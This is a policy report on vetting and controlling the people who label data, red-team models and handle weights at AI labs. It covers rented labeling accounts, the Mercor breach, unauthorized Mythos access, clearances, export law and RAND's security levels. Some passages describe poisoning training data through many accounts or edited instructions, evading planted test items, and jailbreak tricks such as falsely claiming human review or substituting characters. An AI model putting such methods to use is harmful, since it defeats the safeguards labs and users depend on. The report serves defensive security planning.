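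Someone who writes a rubric probably has more influence than someone who ranks two answers, because a lab can reuse the rubric to score many answers. Fewer people are qualified to write a rubric or to notice a bad one.

Most of these jobs are short. One of Dzieza's interviewees, Katya, started a well-paid Mercor project that paused after two days and ended within the week. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI* describes a job that was expected to provide 20 hours a week for two months but provided 10 hours a week for two weeks. Some people do better, including a linguist who told Dzieza about a year of steady work.

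The way labs buy data explains much of this. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists, then pauses the project to see whether the data helped. It may then want different data, a cheaper vendor, or no more data at all. Vendors respond by keeping more people available than they need, without promising them work.

Labs are often several contracts away from the people who label their data. According to Tech Policy Press, some vendors, such as Sama, employ their workers, while others, such as Scale AI's Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task. Contracts may also pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The Decoder, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that Kenyan teams label videos for Chinese companies and get their orders through WhatsApp groups.

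The same vendor may soon serve both American and Chinese AI developers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is looking for clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A chemist who has written rubrics for an American lab could then be invited to write them for a Chinese one. Experienced labelers remember much of what they have learned about a lab's methods, so the chemist could be useful to the Chinese lab without stealing anything.

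### Rented accounts

A vendor may not know who is using an account. Outlier pays people according to where they live, so an American or European account is worth more than an Indian one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as buyers and owners of such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. They found people selling accounts outright, and owners who let someone in a poorer country do the work for a share of the pay.

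The reporters used a Romanian alias to offer 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said the owner of a Canadian account already paid him 50 percent. Another said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud.

Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts for AI training, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. There could be far fewer working rented accounts than these advertisements suggest, because some sellers cheat buyers. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one seller $100 and never received an account.

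Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it looks for fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

Almost everyone in this market seems to want better pay, and some probably do good work. But a hostile government could rent the same accounts, under names that had already passed the vendor's checks, and a manager with 40 accounts could supply enough to defeat a majority vote among labelers. Investigating the account owners' character would not help much, because the owners don't do the labeling.

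### Leaks and break-ins

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and others listed contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale AI said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

This was carelessness and required no insider. It could also have allowed sabotage, because anyone with the link could edit some of the documents. A stranger who changed one line in the instructions could have caused thousands of honest labelers to make the same mistake, which would be much easier than poisoning examples one at a time. Majority voting would not have caught the error, since everyone would have followed the same bad instruction.

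The 2026 breach at Mercor began when an outside hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

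Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The suspension was still in force in July. The hackers may have learned how several labs train their models, although it isn't clear how much of what Lapsus$ claimed was true.

By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over a data breach. The stolen data included workers' biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Vendors collect this kind of data to verify workers' identities and monitor their work. In 2015, the US government disclosed a much larger breach of the same kind, in which hackers took background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Every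 extra check on labelers adds to the data that could be stolen from a vendor, so vendors should delete most of what they collect for a check once they have the result.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to a limited group of organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

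One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get in (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's practices from the Mercor breach, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access reached beyond the vendor's systems, The Next Web reported.

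If the account is right, the contractor's employee was a malicious insider in the sense of misusing access, but apparently did not want to do harm. Bloomberg's source said the group had been using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. This may be the same episode as the misused API key that Anthropic later disclosed, since contractors reached Mythos Preview in both.

| Incident | Cause | What might have prevented it |
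|---|---|---|
| Rented accounts | Deception, mostly for better pay | Repeated checks on who is working |
| Scale AI's documents | Carelessness | Closing the documents to outsiders |
| Mercor breach | Outside attack | Safer software, and keeping less data |
| Mythos Preview | Deliberate misuse of a contractor's access, helped by stolen information | Credentials that work only for assigned models |

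A conventional background check would probably not have prevented any of the four incidents. The contractor's employee is the most likely exception, but an interest in unreleased AI models would be unlikely to disqualify someone from evaluating them. None of the incidents is a known case of data poisoning, so they are better evidence about leaks than about sabotage.

### What a check costs per hour worked

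Vetting is a fixed cost, so its cost per hour of work depends on how long the person stays. The table uses the government's current prices of $455 for a Secret investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one, and assumes $50 for an ordinary commercial records check. A private company can't buy the government's investigations for its labelers, but the prices give a rough idea of what a similarly thorough check would cost.

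| Paid hours | $50 check | $455 check | $5,890 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the Hollywood writer's project) | $2.50 | $22.75 | $294.50 |
| 160 (roughly what the writer expected) | $0.31 | $2.84 | $36.81 |
| 1,000 (a year of steady part-time work) | $0.05 | $0.46 | $5.89 |
| 2,000 (a year of full-time work) | $0.03 | $0.23 | $2.95 |

The Secret-level check adds $22.75 an hour to the cost of someone who works 20 hours. This is more than the $16 an hour that one large Mercor project paid, but about 6 percent of the $400 an hour that a lab might pay an attorney. Labs can therefore afford to check their most expensive experts fairly well even on short projects. A labeler earning $1 an hour would cost far more to vet than to employ, even before the surcharge for inquiries abroad.

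In total, Secret-level checks on 50,000 people would cost about $23 million, which a large lab could pay if it thought the checks would prevent a serious attack. Top Secret investigations would cost about $295 million, and the lab would have to pay again to investigate replacements as people left.

One way to lower the cost is to let workers reuse a check across projects and vendors. Many labelers sign up with several vendors, and each vendor may check them again. A single check that covered eight 20-hour projects would cost the same per hour as a check for one 160-hour project. Vendors would have to trust each other's checks, and workers would need a way to see and correct the shared record.

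Time is also an obstacle. A defense contractor's employee waits more than six months on average for a Secret clearance, whereas Katya had 45 minutes between her offer and her training call. Checks this slow are possible only if vendors vet a pool of people before a lab needs them, and someone has to pay those people to stay in the pool.

### Cleared labelers

American intelligence agencies already buy labeling on stricter terms. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, awarded a contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists it as a firm-fixed-price contract with a ceiling of $708.3 million. The agency's request for proposals allowed orders for up to seven years and described the contract as NGA's largest labeling effort to date (NGA, 2024).

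Enabled Intelligence specializes in labeling for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. Its partners on Sequoia include BAE Systems, a defense company, and Vantor, which operates satellites. Enabled Intelligence describes its labelers as employees based in the United States, and it recruits veterans and neurodivergent people. They mark objects in images so that software can learn to recognize them. Some of this work is for Maven, whose early images went to gig workers. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that other agencies can also buy labeling through Sequoia.

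The ceiling is a limit on orders, so the agency may spend much less. It allows an average of about $101 million a year over seven years, while Mercor took in six times that in six months. Neither the number of labelers nor the price per hour appears to be public. If an hour of cleared labeling cost $100, including supervision and secure rooms, $101 million would buy about a million hours, or around 500 full-time workers. That is about 1 percent of the number of people who had access to Anthropic's models, though many of them worked only occasionally.

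The clearance is probably a small part of what a cleared labeler costs. If a labeler with a Top Secret clearance works full time for five years, the investigation costs about $0.59 an hour. Wages, secure buildings and the long wait before people can start are likely to cost more. The government can afford to vet its labelers thoroughly because they stay long enough to spread out the cost. A lab that hires people for two weeks would pay far more per hour of work for the same investigation.

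Sequoia shows that cleared labeling is possible on a scale of hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody has published a comparison of errors or sabotage that would show whether the resulting data is safer. A company can teach a careful person to mark aircraft in a photograph, but AI labs need skills that are harder to teach, such as chemistry or native-level Malay. Clearances are limited to US citizens, so a lab that adopted Sequoia's rules would lose many of the people who speak the languages its models need to learn.

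Cleared labelers would make the most sense for a small share of a lab's data, such as examples about weapons or about how an AI agent should behave on a government network.

### Cheaper checks

Identity checks are the most useful control for ordinary labelers, because rented accounts undermine most of the others. TELUS Digital's *Fraud prevention best practices when crowdsourcing AI data* describes one vendor's system. Workers show identity documents and take a live video selfie before they start, and afterwards the company monitors their location and verifies them again. TELUS has a product to sell, but it is right to repeat the checks, because a single check at registration confirms only that the account's owner was there that day. Occasional checks during the work make renting an account less convenient, although an owner who sits next to the labeler can still pass them.

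Vendors could also check whether many accounts share a payment destination or a device. Some matches will probably be innocent, because families in some countries share one computer, so vendors should ask the account holders about a match before closing their accounts.

Managed sites give a company much better control. Staff can see who is at each desk, keep phones out and give everyone a machine that connects only to the labeling system. These sites suit repetitive work that takes many hours, but they don't suit a virologist who can spare one evening a week. They also don't guarantee good jobs. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports low wages, insecure work and tight discipline at three of Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda. Supervision may stop badly treated workers from copying data, but their treatment could give them a reason to submit bad data.

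Redundant labels, where several people judge the same item, are worth paying for mainly on samples and sensitive subjects. One person with enough accounts can outvote the other labelers, so money spent on extra labels is largely wasted until the vendor has dealt with account renting.

Planted test items are questions to which the company already knows the answer. They cost little, but they catch carelessness more reliably than malice. If 40 of a labeler's 2,000 comparisons are tests, a labeler who gets 250 of the 2,000 wrong at random will fail about five tests. An honest labeler with a 5 percent error rate will fail about two, so the vendor would need more tests to tell the two apart with much confidence. A saboteur who gives wrong answers only about one company or one political party might fail none. TELUS itself warns that test items and qualification exams may not stop sophisticated adversaries,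 who can imitate legitimate users.

A lab could make the tests more useful by writing some of them about the subjects an attacker would most want to influence. It would have to replace the tests regularly, because labelers talk to each other and will learn to recognize them.

Screening the submitted data has a big advantage over screening people because it works the same way whether the author is a cleared citizen, a student in Nairobi or someone using a rented account. Software can look for the same odd phrase across many accounts, near-identical answers, and examples that reward behavior the lab never asked for. Labs already pause between batches, which is a good time to do this screening. But during a pause they usually test whether the model improved, and a model with a backdoor may improve as expected. A lab would have to search specifically for the triggers that activate backdoors,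 and no method reliably finds triggers planted by a skilled attacker.

Labs can also limit labelers' access. A labeler's credentials should work only for the assigned model and only until the project ends. This would do more to prevent a repeat of the Mythos incident than any question about the labeler's past, without taking the labeler's time or intruding on their privacy.

### What workers pay for security

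Applicants often aren't paid for the time they spend being vetted. Mercor asks them to complete an AI video interview, which takes about 20 minutes according to Contrary Research, and sometimes written exercises. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. If 30 applications each required a new interview, the interviews would take ten unpaid hours, half as long as the Hollywood writer's whole project. Vendors have little reason to limit the number of interviews, because they use software to conduct them and don't pay applicants for their time.

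Unpaid time continues after hiring. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that people are unpaid for about 34 percent of the time they spend on a labeling platform. The article also describes an Outlier worker in India who was waiting to be paid about $20 to $30 for completed work when the company suspended the account for an alleged policy breach. The worker received neither the money nor a proper explanation. A security system that produces false alarms will leave many honest people unpaid in the same way unless the vendor pays for completed work while it investigates.

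Companies sometimes exclude whole countries. Outsource Accelerator reports that Remotasks, Scale AI's labeling platform, shut down in Kenya in March 2024 and locked workers out of their accounts while some were complaining publicly. A vendor can have legitimate reasons to avoid a country, such as sanctions, unreliable records, or a government that can force its citizens to cooperate. But people who lose access don't necessarily stop labeling. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Remotasks' departure may explain why so many of the people offering to work on rented accounts are Kenyan. If so, the exclusion replaced workers the company knew by name with unidentified ones.

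Mercor also requires a background check and tracking software for work that may end within days. Workers told Dzieza that vendors shortened the time allowed for each task and dropped people who were too slow. Some turned off the tracker and worked unpaid to meet the target. A retail specialist whose time limit had fallen from eight hours to three and a half turned off the tracker and pasted a task into ChatGPT and Copilot for help.

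She gave a client's confidential material to two other companies' chatbots without meaning to leak it, and she turned off the monitoring first, as a thief might. If many honest people do this under pressure, the vendor will learn very little from its alarms. Longer deadlines would probably have prevented the leak and made real theft easier to notice.

The government's questions about personal finances would be even less useful for screening labelers. Futurism reports that in a study led by labor researcher Tim Newman, about 86 percent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. A vendor that treated financial trouble as a warning sign would have to suspect most of its workforce. It could instead reduce that trouble by paying workers on time.

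### Stable jobs as a security measure

Employing fewer labelers for longer would help with some of these problems. Checks cost less per hour worked when people stay. Supervisors and colleagues get to know them and are more likely to notice when someone else is using their account. A person with a steady income has less reason to rent out an account and more to lose by getting caught. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, some workers keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one, so insecure work weakens a control that depends on each account belonging to a different person.

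Stable jobs could also prevent grievances. In November 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project that paid $21 an hour and had about 5,000 people in its chat group. It then invited them to do the same work for $16 an hour on a new project, which had no team leaders and where workers could no longer message each other privately. Dzieza found no sabotage, but the research on disgruntled insiders gives a company good reason not to treat thousands of people this way while they write its training data. Mercor's spokesperson said the work is project-based and can end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

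There are serious objections to hiring labelers permanently. Labs don't know what data they will need next month, and a chemist on a permanent contract can't write legal rubrics when demand changes. Some experts already have full-time jobs and want only a few extra hours. Long service also has risks, because most known insiders became disloyal after joining, and a labeler who stays for years will learn more about a lab than one who leaves after a week. No study seems to have tested whether permanent labelers poison or leak less data than temporary ones.

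A lab could try guaranteed hours and vetting on a small scale, starting with its most sensitive subjects. Guaranteeing 500 experts 20 hours a week at $50 an hour would cost $26 million a year. Most of that would pay for work the lab wanted anyway, and if a third of the hours went unused, the lab would waste about $9 million. Secret-level checks on all 500 would add less than $230,000, and the guaranteed hours would make those checks worth doing.

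## Red-teamers: who may test a model for dangerous knowledge

A lab can keep most of its labelers away from questions about weapons, but some of its red-teamers have to ask those questions to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Good testers are also scarce. To judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, a lab needs someone who has grown viruses, and that person may well work at a university in another country.

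Red-teamers do two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what dangerous information a model can provide, so the lab often removes the safeguards, and the tester has to be able to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Safeguard tests check whether someone can get past the protections on the public version. This takes persistence and creativity more than knowledge of weapons. A lab needs a few highly trusted people for capability tests, but it benefits from having many people try to break its safeguards.

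### Staff, contractors, officials and bounty hunters

| | Usual access | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Ordinary hiring checks, plus clearances for some government work |
| Contracted specialists | Similar, for the tests assigned to them | Depends on the contract, and rarely public |
| Government testers | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Clearances for classified tests |
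| Bounty participants | Models with their safeguards on | A short application and a nondisclosure agreement |

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) names Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among the labs' outside evaluators and describes the field as small, with many foreign nationals.

Some labs also employ people with clearances. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that manages clearances and briefings for employees on classified government projects. A lab with such projects could employ its own cleared red-teamers.

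Bounty programs pay members of the public to find flaws. In April 2026, OpenAI began taking applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. This meant a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The company invited a vetted list of trusted testers and reviewed applications from others. In July, it made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

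This light screening is probably enough, because other users can attack the same safeguards without applying. A participant might find a jailbreak and sell it to someone else, but a background check would rarely reveal that intention. The reward at least gives the participant a reason to report the jailbreak.

### Testing by cleared people

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

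The NNSA's testers knew which answers were dangerous but couldn't share everything they knew with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Because Anthropic also had to protect its users' data, the company and the agency tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

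These figures and the overall accuracy of 96.2 percent imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so the test provided little evidence about false alarms. On real traffic, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This seems a good use of clearances, because a few cleared people did the sensitive testing and uncleared engineers got only what they needed to build a defense.

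The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests a wider range of models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the center's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

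SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that earlier testing with the center found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, including claiming that a human had already reviewed the request and substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both. Neither trick requires classified knowledge, so the testers' outside perspective probably mattered more than any clearance they held.

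CAISI also shows how hard it is to find testers with no ties to the labs. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as its director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude a lot of the best candidates.

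Britain's AI Security Institute requires everyone on its chemistry and biology team to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material, though some of its other roles need no vetting. Applicants to the team must have lived in the UK for five of the last ten years, and the institute sponsors them, according to its *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*. The institute's general guidance says this clearance usually requires ten or more years of residence, so the shorter period should open these jobs to many more people. The institute also says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A foreign chemist who has settled in London might therefore qualify, while one in Washington would almost never get an American clearance.

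Cleared testers still need access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that neither company would give the British institute its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

### Restricted Data

Clearances matter most for nuclear weapons, because of a legal category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026) defines it as all data on designing, manufacturing or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or using that material to produce energy. The department has declassified the design and operation of commercial and research reactors, so an uncleared tester can ask a model about them with little risk.

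Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no clearance and used only public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public material to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Energy Department sued, and a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model could similarly produce Restricted Data by combining public facts into a bomb design. They also suggest that a model might itself be "born secret" if nothing stops it from revealing nuclear information. Red-teamers often use a version of the model without safeguards, so this possibility affects them more than most employees.

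The doctrine is less settled than this may suggest. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Criminal penalties also require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. This requirement should protect most honest testers, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the 1979 case inferred the second condition largely from how dangerous the information was.

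An uncleared tester also can't tell a working design from convincing nonsense, because the correct answers are secret, and a cleared colleague may not be allowed to say which it is. The Department of Energy warns that when American experts analyze another country's nuclear program, even a simple statement about whether a design is viable can be Restricted Data. The same presumably applies to a design written by a model.

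Outside the Defense Department, anyone who sees Restricted Data at the Secret level or above needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest. Uncleared staff can still test whether a model refuses to discuss weapon design. If it doesn't refuse, they should probably stop and let the NNSA judge the answer.

### When a test result is an export

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data, but export law may cover the results of tests in those subjects. The State Department controls information needed to make military items, and the Commerce Department controls information about many items with both civilian and military uses. Both define the information by its content, so the same rules apply whether a person or a model wrote it.

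Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of this idea. With help from an expert who used to do such analyses for the State Department, the institute asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the tests show how far the law might reach, but not how useful the models would be to an arms program.

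Export controls exempt published information, but the exemption doesn't cover confidential test results, and a model may combine public facts into something new. Showing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, so a lab may need a license before one employee can show another a transcript.

Whether a lab needs permission to share a model's answer with a foreign colleague depends on the subject and the colleague's nationality. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the Commerce Department lets nationals of 43 countries, including most Western allies, receive certain biological technology without a license. The State Department requires permission to share controlled data on biological agents adapted for military use, even with Canadian or British nationals, and its policy is to refuse permission for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always know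 which rules will apply before the model produces an answer.

Just Security suggests that labs may have to keep some foreign employees off tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work. This is much better for those employees than losing all access, as Anthropic's foreign staff did for about two weeks in June 2026 after a letter from the Commerce Department. But an employee with access to an internal model could ask it the same questions outside the test. Just Security recommends logging employees' questions and the model's answers, which would at least leave a record if that happened.

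These rules could make the tests worse. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and a license can take a month or more, while labs often try to finish an evaluation within weeks. The agencies can issue authorizations that last several years, which would help with regular testers but not with an expert the lab needs once. Even Americans face some uncertainty, because a separate rule bars them from providing services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule shouldn't apply to honest testing, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm that.

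OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the White House for a general authorization that would let vetted personnel do this testing without individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for people from low-risk countries, at organizations that screen staff, keep records and accept audits. Labs have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the current rules give them a good reason to test a model before release, because they may be liable for what it tells foreign users once it is public. The narrower exemption would keep that incentive, though it would not help a Chinese virologist with a clean record.

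### A few cleared testers or many uncleared ones

Suppose each tester has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. A team of 20 cleared people would find it about a third of the time, and 200 uncleared people about 98 percent of the time. In practice, people with the same training tend to try the same things, so the small team would probably find it less often.

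A larger group is also more likely to include someone malicious. If one person in 1,000 is malicious, the chance of including at least one is about 2 percent with 20 testers and 18 percent with 200. That risk is easy to justify if the testers are attacking the public version, which malicious people can already use, but not if all 200 can use a model that will explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

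There is some evidence that international groups find important problems. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* by experts in the United States, Switzerland and Britain who exposed and helped fix weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A test open only to cleared Americans would have excluded some of them.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding in its bounty, so even a winner can't tell outsiders what went wrong. An executive order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. The Federation of American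 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith".

Labs and agencies have good reasons to hide working jailbreaks and weapons recipes. They could still publish how many people tested a model, what expertise they had, how long they spent and how often they succeeded.

### Controls for the people who test

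Vetting is easier to justify for capability testers than for most labelers, because there are few testers and each can see very dangerous material. At the government's price for a Top Secret investigation, checking 100 people would cost $589,000. A private lab's checks would have to be less thorough, but it could afford a careful identity check and a review of foreign contacts. It should also check expertise, because a tester who only pretends to know virology could do serious harm without meaning to, by declaring a dangerous answer harmless.

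Monitoring has to deal with testers who find a weakness and don't report it. The logs would contain the successful attack, but somebody would have to recognize it. A lab could have two groups test the same model independently. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy flaws. A lab could also leave a known flaw in place and see who reports it, though a tester who doesn't report it is more likely to be careless than hostile.

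Compartmentalization works well between subjects, since a virologist rarely needs to see transcripts about nerve agents. But if a lab divides the steps of making one weapon among several testers, none of them can judge whether the model could guide a beginner through the whole process. Somebody has to see all the steps, and that person needs the strictest vetting.

Two-person control makes more sense for taking transcripts out of the test system than for the testing itself. A single page could contain everything a thief needs, and putting a second expert beside every tester would use up people whom labs already struggle to find. A tester who discovers that a model will help with an attack should still be able to warn the safety team immediately, then send the transcript once a second person has approved it.

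## Engineers and researchers: access, nationality and speed

Red-teamers can test a model without access to its weights, but some of a lab's engineers need that access to start training runs, move the weights between machines and repair whatever breaks. Many researchers who never open the weight files still know enough about the lab's methods to help a competitor. Most proposals for personnel security at AI companies are about these two groups. They are hard to replace, and a large share of them come from abroad.

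### RAND's five levels

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from RAND, an American research organization, which interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent the theft of model weights (RAND, 2024). Each level lists measures that should usually stop a certain class of attacker, starting with amateurs at SL1, and includes everything in the levels below it. From SL2 upward, the measures for staff become steadily stricter.

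| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures that concern staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Regular security training, drills, strict rules for remote work |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An insider threat program, monitoring of people who use the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | A more advanced insider program, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors and others with influence |
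| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

SL2 does not address insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A lab could therefore reach SL2 with very little protection against its own engineers.

In an integrity test, an employer secretly gives someone a chance to break a rule and watches what they do. For example, a stranger might offer an engineer money for a file. Unlike a background check, this examines present conduct. But an honest engineer who learns of the test may resent it, and resentment is a common motive for sabotage. Only two of RAND's 32 experts specialized in insider threats, so the advice about staff probably has a weaker basis than the advice about computers.

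The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure them without cutting the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. Suppose one authorized person in 1,000 would steal the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 63 percent with 1,000 authorized people and about 3 percent with 30. Vetting is unlikely to reduce the risk by nearly as much. But 30 people may be too few to keep several training runs going day and night.

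RAND proposes a mostly technical way around this. Few of the people who use the weights need to copy them, so a lab can have the rest work through software that runs the model and returns only the results. Hundreds of researchers could then keep using the weights, while only a few dozen engineers could copy them.

### The five tiers of the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard would keep the weights in closed enclaves. They also sort every job at a lab into one of five sensitivity levels, a system they call the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances.

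| Tier | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access, with a disclosure form, a confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring and new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Much the same agreements and monitoring, for somewhat more sensitive jobs |
| SenL-3 | Adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
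| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights, with intensive monitoring, restrictions after they leave and new screening every 13 months |

Staff in every tier, including the lowest, would fill in a "Private SF-86", a form modeled on the government's long questionnaire. Just Security's proposal would not require anything like it from most employees. The lighter approach seems better for people with no special access, since collecting their answers would prevent very little and leave the lab with another sensitive file to protect.

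Private vetting is also weaker than the government's, because lying on an SF-86 is a crime, while someone who lies to a lab mainly risks losing the job. Restrictions after employment would be limited in California, which voids most noncompete agreements. A lab there could forbid a former custodian to share secrets but could rarely stop them from joining a competitor.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5, which they think must withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A cover story built with those resources would probably survive a commercial background check and a few interviews. They also leave open how a lab could screen people who are not US citizens, or who work in its foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. A lab can check an American's court records, employers and addresses in one country,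 but most of the useful records on a researcher who arrived last year may be in a country whose government is the suspected adversary.

### What companies have agreed to in Europe

RAND's scale and the SL5 draft are proposals that no lab has to follow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is closer to a commitment. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

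Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. The checks also cover people who could reach the systems that control access. Signatories review who may access the weights at least every six months, limit how many people can do so without protective software in between, train staff to recognize and report insider threats, and run periodic integrity tests.

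Most labelers fall outside the background checks because they can't access the model weights. Companies instead agree to examine the training data for signs of tampering, which is probably the better control for labelers. The code doesn't specify how thorough the background checks must be, so one company might interview an engineer's former colleagues while another might only search criminal records. European data protection law also restricts how private employers use criminal records.

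### What the labs have said about themselves

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticized the security commitments that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned Security Level 2 (SL2) on RAND's scale, which isn't designed to stop insiders. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo helped write RAND's scale and judges companies by it. Both companies may have promised more since then.

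| | Commitments and stated policy | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The EU code, and a 2026 recommendation that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive | Two people authorize access to weights, according to the company in 2025 |
| OpenAI | The EU code, and a 2025 framework that Nevo found lacking in concrete measures | Information tenting and fingerprint scanners, according to press reports in 2025 |
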